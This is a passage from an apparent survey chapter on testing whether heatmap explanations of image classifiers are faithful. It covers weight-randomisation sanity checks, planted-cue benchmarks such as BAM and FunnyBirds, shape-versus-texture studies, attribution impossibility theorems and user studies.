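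With the strict rule, EQO's insertion area fell to 0.512 on VGG-16 and 0.590 on ResNet-50, and ρ fell to 0.360 and 0.422, in line with ordinary heatmaps. The looser rule gave areas of 0.566 and 0.626, with ρ at 0.423 and 0.458. Both versions still beat the existing methods on insertion, but success on black images dropped to 0.4% or less. EQO's advantage over existing methods had come largely, but not entirely, from rerouting.

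Another version of the rule shows why one check isn't enough. Its ρ on VGG-16 looked normal at 0.424, but it could still get a black image classified as 95.2% of the requested classes.

Zhang and McMillan point out that ρ can rank heatmaps but has no threshold above which an explanation counts as unfaithful. It also depends on how the filters are chosen and what replaces their activations. They replaced the activations with zero, and when they tried average activations instead, some ratios exceeded 1. They tested insertion with zero, blurred and single-colour baselines, and suggest that more realistic fills might allow less rerouting.

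The ordinary heatmaps in the study showed little sign of rerouting, so the result is more a warning about the insertion test than a case against Grad-CAM or RISE. But it limits what a good insertion score can support. Suppose that restoring only a cat's head to a blank image brings back the label "cat". The head is then enough to produce the label, but the network may have reached it through filters for fur and round outlines that played little part in the original decision. To support the claim that filters that detect heads were responsible, a researcher would also have to switch those filters off and show that the restored head no longer produces the label.

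## Comparing explanations across altered, retrained and different networks

A faithful explanation should change when the network's computation changes. Researchers can therefore test an explanation method by altering a network, retraining it or replacing it with another, and checking whether the explanation changes too.

### Scrambling the weights

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, so its output can't explain one. Yet Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) show in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this output looks strikingly like some popular heatmaps. To test whether heatmap methods also ignore the network, they replaced trained weights with random numbers and compared the heatmaps before and after.

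They start with the layer that produces the class scores, randomise its weights and make a new heatmap. Then they randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights are left. In a variant, they randomise one layer and keep all the others. They ran the test on Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, and on small networks for digits and clothing. They compared the heatmaps using measures that included the rank correlation between pixel values and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch.

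| Method | How it scores a pixel | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate at which the class score changes with the pixel | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of feature maps | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, but with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Almost none |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Product of the previous two | Almost none |
| Gradient times input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
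| Integrated gradients | Average gradient on the way from a baseline image, times the pixel's distance from the baseline | Signs change, but the object stays visible |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass their tests and that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear, because its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of the two methods that failed.

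The second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of those labels. On new images, these networks did no better than chance. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, and integrated gradients still showed the digit's shape. Someone who saw only the integrated gradients map could easily have mistaken it for a real explanation.

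### Why the object stays visible

Multiplying the gradient by the input copies the image into the heatmap. In an image of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient, and only the digit can appear. Random weights scramble the signs of the remaining values but leave the digit's outline. The rank correlation with the original heatmap therefore fell to zero almost at once when the researchers kept the signs, but stayed well above zero when they ignored the signs. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports a similar effect for layer-wise relevance propagation, whose map still showed a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights.

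Convolution can also produce edges in a gradient map without any learning. Suppose the left half of a row of pixels has brightness 1 and the right half has brightness 5. A network slides one filter with weights 2, −3 and 2 along the row, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Within either flat half, each pixel has a gradient of 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, whatever its brightness. At the first bright pixel, the filter's output is 2 × 1 − 3 × 5 + 2 × 5 = −3, so the ReLU outputs zero and that position contributes nothing to the gradient. The gradients of the three pixels around the edge become −1, 4 and −1, so the map marks the edge even though the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues derive this for a network with a single convolutional layer and suggest that something similar may happen in deeper ones.

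### When the task hides a difference

Guided backpropagation may have failed partly because of the images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. An untrained network responds to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network uses it because the digit determines the label. Correct heatmaps for the two networks could look alike, so their similarity would not count against the method. Many ImageNet photographs show one centred object and may have the same effect.

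Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network must ignore something that an untrained one would not. They paired photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso with a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the object from the first group. Its accuracy was about 77%. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but highlighted both objects for the same network before this training and for one with random weights. In another task, a network learned to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Its saliency maps for complete digits also looked clearly different from those of a random network.

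The evidence is a set of example heatmaps, without similarity scores over many images. A few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights, but they don't show that the method is useful for ordinary photographs. If a trained and an untrained network give the same map for a photograph of a bird, both maps may be correct, but neither shows what the network learned. Yona and Greenfeld worry that the test may be too easy. With suitable tasks, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation pass it, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

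### Noise and unscrambled layers

A method can also do well on the randomisation test for a bad reason. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that the test's results conflict with those of occlusion tests. They replaced the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although the gradient methods had done better on the randomisation test.

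Part of the conflict comes from SSIM. Its formula includes the covariance between two patches, which is close to zero when their values are unrelated, so a method that returned fresh random noise every time would get nearly the best possible score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps gradient methods pass.

Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact for much of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the score can't depend on it whatever the weights above them are, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues found this pattern in VGG-16 when they kept the first 12 layers and randomised the rest. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. If two equally large groups of activations enter a unit with random weights, and one group is ten times as strong as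 the other, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is arctan(1/10)/π, or about 3%, by the paper's formula.

Skip connections preserve even more of the signal, because they let much of it bypass a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the new logits were clearly correlated with the old ones. The heatmap hardly changed, which is the right result for a network that still behaves much as it did before.

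Several of these researchers helped develop both layer-wise relevance propagation and an early occlusion test, so they are not neutral about the comparison. Their occlusion results also have the weaknesses of deletion tests, as they partly concede. But their argument about noise follows from the formula for SSIM and doesn't depend on those results. They conclude that randomisation can show whether a heatmap responds to the weights, but not which of two responsive methods is better.

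Researchers still run the test routinely. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that its heatmaps for a ResNet-18 became less similar to the originals as more layers were randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also reports low similarity and interprets it as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because a map of random noise would also have low similarity.

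Filter-based explanations need a different standard from whether the heatmap changes. *SUNY* (2023), a method that can build its heatmaps from filters, passed the randomisation test on VGG-16 because its maps for an example photograph changed. Randomising the layers above a filter that detects heads doesn't change what the filter detects, so a faithful explanation should still label it a head filter and change only the filter's contribution to the class score.

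### Equal outputs, different explanations

Random weights destroy a network's accuracy. Differences between the explanations of networks that work equally well are harder to interpret. These explanations should match if Jacovi and Goldberg's model assumption is true, but adjusting a network can change its heatmaps while leaving its outputs almost the same.

Ordinary training can produce such differences too. Suppose two face networks predict lipstick equally well, one from the lips and the other from the eyes. No single ranking of lips and eyes is faithful to both. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, claims more generally that when features are correlated and equally good models use them differently, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. The paper reports that a proof-checking program has verified its four-line core proof. For the two face networks, a researcher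 can let the ranking differ between the networks, accept a wrong ranking for one of them, or leave lips and eyes unranked. Letting the ranking differ is not a problem if the aim is to explain one particular network.

### Six networks that judge authenticity

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) compared heatmaps from networks that predict how authentic a picture looks to people. They used 1,367 AI-generated images, each rated by the same 25 people. They kept the weights of six pretrained CNNs fixed and attached a small new network, or head, to each one to convert its output into a rating. They trained the head ten times per CNN, with different random starting weights and different splits of the images.

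Before making Grad-CAM maps, they removed filters from the last convolutional layer one at a time, as long as this improved predictions for the images they wanted to explain. This removed 8% to 41% of the filters on average, depending on the CNN. The maps therefore come from slightly different networks than the ones whose accuracy appears below. The last column is the average correlation between maps from different training runs of the head.

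| CNN | Correlation with human ratings | Same, after allowing for image quality | Grad-CAM agreement across retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| VGG-19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| VGG-16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

The networks were only roughly equal at the task. People's ratings were not perfectly consistent, so no network could be expected to reach a correlation above about 0.82.

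Agreement across retrainings was high, but the CNNs differed more clearly on a stricter measure, the average overlap (IoU) of the 5% of pixels with the highest scores. This was 0.41 for DenseNet-161, 0.46 for EfficientNet-B3 and at least 0.77 for the others. LIME maps also agreed well across retrainings, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.88. Because the CNNs were fixed and only the heads were retrained, every retraining used the same feature maps. The results therefore show that different heads weighted those maps similarly, but not that training a whole CNN again would give the same explanation.

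Grad-CAM maps from different CNNs had low to moderate correlations, far below those between maps from the same CNN. Re Depaolini and Hasson also used pixel masking, which sets squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels a side to zero and records how the predicted rating changes. The masking maps had correlations near zero for every pair of CNNs except the two VGGs, whose maps had a correlation of 0.35. LIME maps also generally agreed little across CNNs. These results are averages, and correlations varied widely between images, with masking maps for some images exceeding 0.5.

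### Different evidence or unreliable maps

Networks with similar accuracy may still rely on different parts of an image, and if they do, faithful maps should differ. For example, two sets of predictions that each have a correlation of 0.6 with the ratings can have a correlation as low as −0.28 with each other.

The study also contains direct evidence that the networks use different information. People's ratings of authenticity correlated at 0.84 with their ratings of image quality. When Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for quality, the VGG predictions had almost no remaining relation to authenticity, while those of the other four were still weakly related to it. The VGGs had mainly learned to judge quality, which would explain why their Grad-CAM maps differed from the rest. Averaging the predictions of all 60 trained networks raised the correlation with the ratings to 0.73, from 0.64 for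 the best CNN in that experiment. This also suggests that the CNNs provide partly different information, although averaging would help somewhat just by cancelling random errors.

But some of the disagreement probably comes from the methods. Grad-CAM maps showed moderate agreement among the four CNNs other than the VGGs, while pixel-masking maps showed almost none. The Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, and the researchers averaged ten per CNN. The masking maps are much finer, and each came from a single trained version. On average, LIME's simple models accounted for only 44% to 60% of the variation in the networks' outputs. The study didn't include randomisation tests of its own.

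A masking map records how a network responded to each blacked-out square, so different maps mean different responses. The networks could still have used the same parts of the intact image but reacted differently to the unfamiliar squares. A further experiment could help test this by covering the regions from both networks' maps in each network's input, with several kinds of fill. If each network's prediction changed more when its own regions were covered than when the other's were, the maps would probably differ because the networks use different parts of the image.

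Re Depaolini and Hasson mainly want to know which cues people use, so disagreement between networks' heatmaps is a problem for them under either reading. They conclude that heatmaps from a network that predicts human ratings are weak evidence about human perception. But if the goal is to explain one network's decision, a different heatmap from another network is not an objection.

### An impossibility theorem

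A heatmap can also fail to answer the question a user brings to it. A common question is whether a small change to a feature, such as making a pixel brighter, would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that widely used methods can do no better than guessing at this. Their theorem has four premises:

- The method is complete, so its attributions add up to the score minus the average score on a baseline.
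- The method is linear. If the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone.
- The class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with many different behaviours farther away. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.
- At least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user asks about.

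SHAP and integrated gradients are complete and linear. With a single feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, so a small example is possible. Suppose a pixel's brightness is 0.5, the baseline is 0 and the user asks about values between 0.4 and 0.6. The table gives the scores of four invented networks. Between the listed brightness values, the scores change in straight lines.

| Network | Score at 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | Attribution |
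|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A slightly brighter pixel raises the score in A, lowers it in B and has no effect in C, but all three have an attribution of 1. C and D are identical throughout the range the user cares about, but their attributions differ. The attribution correctly gives the difference between the scores at 0.5 and 0, which is not what the user asked for.

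The general theorem covers any rule that uses only the attribution to tell two behaviours apart. Such a rule has a lowest chance of being right over all networks with the first behaviour, and another over all networks with the second. These two chances add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

This worst-case result doesn't show that SHAP misleads people about most trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence about more typical cases. In a family of simple curves with randomly chosen shapes, the attribution's sign disagreed with the slope's at least a quarter of the time. They also trained CNNs on three sets of small images and tested whether attribution methods could show whether to raise or lower a pixel's value to increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the pixel at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing on both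 questions, but so were the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. These experiments tested single pixels, which usually have little effect on the output, so they are weaker evidence about heatmaps of whole regions.

### What remains possible

The theorem doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, because the attributions then determine how the score changes. For a small enough change, the gradient gives the right answer even in a complicated network. For larger changes, a user can run the network on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to ten watermark pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This guarantee requires a known limit on how fast the network's output can change.

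Scoring groups of features may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but also gives a positive result for attributions to groups. For example, one score for a cat's whole head may be more meaningful than separate scores for its pixels.

Bilodeau and colleagues state their theorem for input features, which need not be pixels. A researcher can treat a layer's filter activations as the input and the layers above it as the model. If those layers include several ReLU layers, they may be rich enough for the theorem to apply to SHAP or integrated gradients over filters. An attribution of 3 points to a head filter would then not establish that a slightly stronger activation would raise the cat score. The theorem doesn't cover inactive filters, because it requires a value that can move both up and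 down, and a ReLU's output can't fall below zero.

The theorem doesn't apply when only averaging and one linear layer follow the filters, because the calculated contributions are then exact. It also doesn't apply to gradient times activation when several ReLU layers follow the filters, because that method generally leaves a constant unassigned and so isn't complete.

The theorem also doesn't apply to filter labels, which assign no share of the score, or to ablation, which reruns the network and needs no attribution.

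## Tests in which the right answer is known beforehand

When two methods explain the same decision differently, researchers usually can't tell which is right, because nobody knows what the network used. In the lipstick study, the network had picked up its shortcut by accident. Researchers come closest to knowing the right answer when they plant a shortcut themselves. They train a network on images in which a chosen cue predicts the label, then check whether an explanation points to that cue.

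A network may ignore a cue that predicts the label, so adding such a cue to the images does not establish the right explanation. An earlier benchmark gave dogs and birds different backgrounds, on the assumption that the network would rely on the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same images and found that it did well with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both. A heatmap that highlighted the animal could therefore fail the test even if it was correct.

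To check that a network uses the planted cue, experimenters can add or remove the cue and measure the change in the network's predictions, or they can make everything else in the image useless for predicting the label.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built the BAM benchmark by pasting ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, onto photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 images of each combination, or 100,000 in all, so neither the object nor the scene helps predict the other. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene. The table shows the accuracy of both networks; random guessing would give 10%.

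| Network | Whole image | Object removed | Scene replaced with grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the object | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Names the scene | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

The first network needs the object, while the second does slightly better without it. A heatmap should therefore clearly give a pasted dog more importance in the first network than in the second, although nobody can say how much it should give in either.

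In a finer version, Yang and Kim trained a series of scene networks. For the first, they pasted a dog onto every image of one kind of scene, bamboo forest. For each later network they added dogs to one more kind, until all ten had them. When only bamboo forests had dogs, the network recognised 97% of bamboo forests with the dog and 78% without it. When every scene had dogs, the figures were 95% and 93%. Removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when six or fewer kinds of scene had dogs, but by almost nothing when seven or more did.

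TCAV, which tests concept directions, and Grad-CAM followed these drops most closely and showed the largest difference between the object network and the scene network. The output of guided backpropagation hardly changed, and the edges of the dog stayed visible whether or not the dog mattered.

Another test used only the scene network and checked whether an explanation method gave a region less importance when an object was pasted over it than when the original scene was visible. A method that picked regions at random would pass about half the time. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best.

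Finally, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it barely changed the network's output. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still gave the dog much more importance than the scene in over 80% of images. This result is less conclusive, because a nearly unchanged output shows only that the dog had little net effect. The dog could raise a score through some filters and lower it by about the same amount through others. Yang and Kim kept only the positive values in each heatmap, so a correct map could highlight such a dog.

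### Labels that only the planted cue predicts

Zhou and colleagues changed image labels so that only a deliberate alteration to the images would help a network predict them. They took photographs of two similar bird species, kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. A network that uses only the birds can then expect an accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50% when r = 0.5. They then altered every photograph in one of the two relabelled classes by adding a watermark, blurring the border, darkening the centre, or adding a vertical stripe of shifted colour or noise.

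Any network that scores far above 50% must be using the alteration. With 200 test images, the probability of getting 190 right by random guessing is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks this way, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, they calculated the share of each heatmap that fell inside the altered region F,

share = Σ_{i in F} |s_i| / Σ_i |s_i|,

where s_i is the importance of pixel i. F covers the places where the alteration could appear, even in photographs without it, because a missing watermark is evidence for the other class. The share should be close to 100%.

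None of the five methods tested reached this consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% inside regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods generally detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead people about why a network chose the class without watermarks.

Grad-CAM fell short even though on this network it is the same as class activation mapping, which is exact for the last feature maps. The filters that produce these maps have large receptive fields, so a heatmap can be exact for the maps and still highlight the wrong pixels.

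A share of 100% may be too strict for some methods. A bird's feathers can slightly affect a network's score without ever changing its decision, and a heatmap that explains the score should include them. This could explain some of the shortfall, but not why the results depended so much on the type of alteration. It also doesn't explain why most heatmaps showed little or no trend towards the alteration as a network became more accurate during training and so relied on it more. The clear exception was SHAP with watermarks. SHAP also did better when the watermark was larger, but people most need explanations for cues they would otherwise overlook.

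When r is above 0.5, the birds carry some information again, and there is no single right way to divide the credit. Shapley values, the principle behind SHAP, still give a minimum for the planted cue's share. Suppose r = 0.7 and the network is perfect. The cue raises accuracy from 50% to 100% if we add it first, and from at most 70% to 100% if we add it after the birds. The average gain is at least 40 of the 50 points, so the cue should get at least 80% of the credit, but many heatmaps gave it less.

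Zhou and colleagues recommend that before developers use an explanation method on a real network, they train a similar network that must use a known cue and check that the method finds that cue.

### Birds with removable parts

An explanation such as "because of the beak" has to be tested on individual parts. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) does this with computer-drawn birds. Each of its 50 invented species has a different combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, out of 2,592 possible combinations. The program can redraw a bird from the same angle without its beak, leaving no hole or grey patch.

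The researchers also trained the networks on incomplete birds. In half of the 50,000 training images, they removed a random number of parts, from none to all five, and labelled each incomplete bird with every species it could still belong to. Removing a part is therefore unlikely to lower the score by making the image look strange, as it can in ordinary deletion tests.

They measure how much each part matters by removing it and recording how far the logit falls. Suppose removing the beak, wings, tail, eyes and feet lowers the logit by 6, 4, 3, 1 and 0 points. A heatmap that ranks the tail above the wings but otherwise ranks the parts correctly has a rank correlation of 0.9 with these falls. The published scores are equal to (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation, so a score of 0.5 means no correlation. The last column below shows the scores converted back to ρ.

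The other two columns concern the highlighted parts as a group. A part counts as highlighted if its share of the heatmap exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set to best balance missing important parts against including unimportant ones. BagNet and ProtoPNet are networks that supply their own explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches, and ProtoPNet compares patches with examples from the training images.

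| Network | Explanation | Same label with only the highlighted parts | Different label without them | Rank correlation of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 97% | 93% | 0.50 |
| VGG-16 | Integrated gradients | 92% | 92% | 0.34 |
| VGG-16 | RISE | 73% | 70% | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 74% | 69% | 0.10 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 94% | 88% | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 75% | 74% | 0.12 |
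| BagNet | Its own | 98% | 91% | 0.52 |
| ProtoPNet | Its own | 91% | 92% | −0.52 |

Many methods found a group of parts that was enough to produce the label and whose removal changed it. They were much worse at ranking the parts. The highest correlation among the 24 combinations of network and method was only 0.58, for RISE on a transformer.

Grad-CAM did far better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, although its calculation is exact only for ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues suggest that coarse methods such as Grad-CAM do badly because they locate small parts poorly.

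The two group tests aren't enough, because ProtoPNet did well on both while marking about 42% of the unimportant parts as important. In a separate check of 1,000 of its patches, only 510 touched the same part of the bird as the training example they were supposed to resemble, and 26.3% of the patches touched no part.

The low correlations may be partly due to the test itself. Only 50 of the 2,592 combinations are used, so two or three parts are often enough to identify a species. Removing any one part may then change the logit only slightly, and the order of five small changes means little. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing parts one at a time assumes that the parts act independently, which may not be true of the network. They add that one importance value per part may be too simple to describe what the network does.

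### How far the results carry over

Networks trained on planted cues are probably simpler than those in ordinary use. They depend on one strong cue or a few cleanly separable parts, while a network trained on photographs may combine many weak, overlapping cues. Hesse and colleagues found that adding real backgrounds and textured parts made little difference to their analysis, because the networks learned to ignore them. However, the parts still varied independently of one another, unlike the parts of real birds.

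Yang and Kim regard their benchmark, BAM, as an easy test, so a method that fails it will probably fail on harder cases, but passing doesn't guarantee that a method will work on them. This reasoning is good for BAM, where the cue is a whole dog, but less convincing when the cue is faint stripes of noise, which could be harder to show on a heatmap than a cat's head.

### Fur or the shape of the head

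Researchers can also take a network trained on ordinary photographs and control the cues in the test images. The best-known experiments of this kind compare shape with texture. They are directly relevant to the claim that a network classified an image as a cat "because of the head", which suggests that it detected an arrangement of ears, eyes and muzzle. A network that responded only to the texture of fur could also produce a heatmap over the head, and a filter for facial fur could pass an overlap test as a head detector.

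Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used a program that redraws one image in the style of another to give a photograph of a cat the texture of elephant skin. People still see a cat, but a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, followed by "indri" (a lemur) at 26.4%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet rely strongly on texture. When they trained the same type of network on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, it learned to rely on shape.

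The usual summary of such an experiment is

shape bias = (answers that match the shape) / (answers that match the shape or the texture).

Shape bias counts only shape and texture answers. A network that gives 80 shape answers and 20 texture answers has a shape bias of 0.8, and so does one that gives 8 shape answers, 2 texture answers and 90 wrong ones. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that networks such as ResNet-50 prefer texture in 70–80% of trials.

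Later work found that the images were biased towards texture, because the program applies the elephant skin to the background as well as to the cat. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) made the background white and then gradually restored it, and the network's preference for texture rose in proportion. In the *Visual Anagrams* study, clearing the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on altered textures had. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds examples in which the supposed texture contains recognisable outlines of the second object.

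Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that such images also force a choice. A network may prefer the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues without needing it in an ordinary photograph. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained:

- To disrupt overall shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
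- To disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear, they used a 6 × 6 grid.
- To weaken texture, they smoothed fine detail while keeping strong edges.
- To remove colour, they turned the image grey.

Twenty people and 12 networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. People saw each image for a fifth of a second. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

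| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and that modern training can reduce this reliance. However, they did not weaken the cues equally. By their own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Some of the gap between 27.6% and 79.5% could therefore arise because the shuffle removed more of its cue. They also point out that shuffling creates artificial edges between tiles. A further experiment that weakened two cues at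 once supports their conclusion better, because accuracy was highest when shape was left intact.

The features that networks rely on also vary by class and by field. For 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, recognition depended more on local shape than on texture. Zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls were among the classes for which it depended unusually little on local shape. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs did, and networks trained on medical images depended more on colour.

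The explanation "because of the head" is too strong, whether the network uses outlines or fur. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle, so it rarely needed an intact head, and pieces of one were often enough. To find out whether it used the pieces' outlines or their fur, a researcher could shuffle or smooth only the head in a photograph and record how much the "head" filter's activation and contribution change.

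### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In all these tests, the experimenters know which cue to look for, but someone checking a real network for shortcuts usually does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

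To confirm that a network used the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They described a network as relying on the cue if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they used normal networks in which each of the three cues switched the prediction to its class less than 10% of the time.

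When the researchers knew the cue and tested images that contained it, heatmaps and TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective at detecting the blur. Heatmaps also highlighted a cue in networks that did not use it. When the researchers used only images without the cue, none of the methods reliably distinguished networks that relied on the cue from those that did not.

The explanations may still be faithful despite that last failure. On an X-ray without a tag, a network that depends on tags may use the bones much as a normal network does, and a faithful heatmap would then look normal. To see the dependence, a user would need an image that contains the tag, but a user who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to look for one.

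Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants saw explanations and others saw only predictions. None of the explanations helped participants detect a faulty network unless they had been told about possible shortcuts. Even then, only TCAV helped, and only when the shortcut cue was visible. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and reaches a more favorable conclusion about some methods.

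### Do explanations help people predict the network?

Borowski and colleagues tested whether images help people predict a feature map's response. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested something more demanding, whether heatmaps help people predict the whole network's decision. They studied 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios and found that the benefit of a given method varied widely between scenarios. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that the same heatmaps will help on another. As Jacovi and Goldberg warned, even a consistent benefit would not prove that the heatmaps are faithful.

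*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people judge individual predictions. Nearly 1,000 participants saw explanations from Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges comparisons with training examples in a decision tree. The explanations made participants trust the predictions, including incorrect ones, but did not help them tell which were correct. A faithful explanation can also have this effect, because an accurate account of a mistake may look much like an accurate account of a correct decision.

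*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which opinions differ greatly. It also objects that HIVE hid how strongly each training example matched the image, and sorted the examples by class, although many part-prototype networks do not use them that way. The last two objections concern ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, so they cast little doubt on the results for Grad-CAM.

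## Networks whose explanation is part of the computation

Most of the tests so far check whether an explanation matches a calculation that nobody can read. Some researchers propose avoiding this problem by building a classifier whose decision is a short, readable function of the patterns it detects, so that the explanation is the last step of the calculation. Such a design has to pass two checks, and a network can pass either one and fail the other. The listed terms must add up exactly to the score, and their names must be accurate, so that a term called "head" responds to heads.

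### The argument against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues from five premises that courts and hospitals should use models that are interpretable from the start. She defines a black box as a function that is too complicated for anyone to understand, or one that its owner keeps secret.

Rudin denies that interpretability necessarily costs accuracy. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and the team gained more by reading the models and correcting the data. A three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts that needs more than 130 inputs. Both examples use tables of meaningful features, and Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder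 to define for images. She still thinks designers can build some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy. The evidence for this is mixed, as training filters to detect single parts made VGG-16 worse at recognising one kind of animal but better at telling six apart.

Her next premise is that an explanation of a black box can't be perfectly faithful, because it would then equal the model and nobody would need the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and users who don't know where can't trust it. This is a good argument against using a simpler model to imitate the whole black box, which is what she has in mind, but it doesn't apply to an explanation of a single step. Class activation mapping divides a logit exactly among the last feature maps. It can be exact without replacing the network because it leaves the lower layers unexplained. Built-in explanations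 often cover only the last step too, and are then incomplete in the same way.

Rudin also argues, more convincingly, that matching a model's outputs isn't enough. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS that depended on race, then claimed that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race could imitate COMPAS well even if COMPAS never used it.

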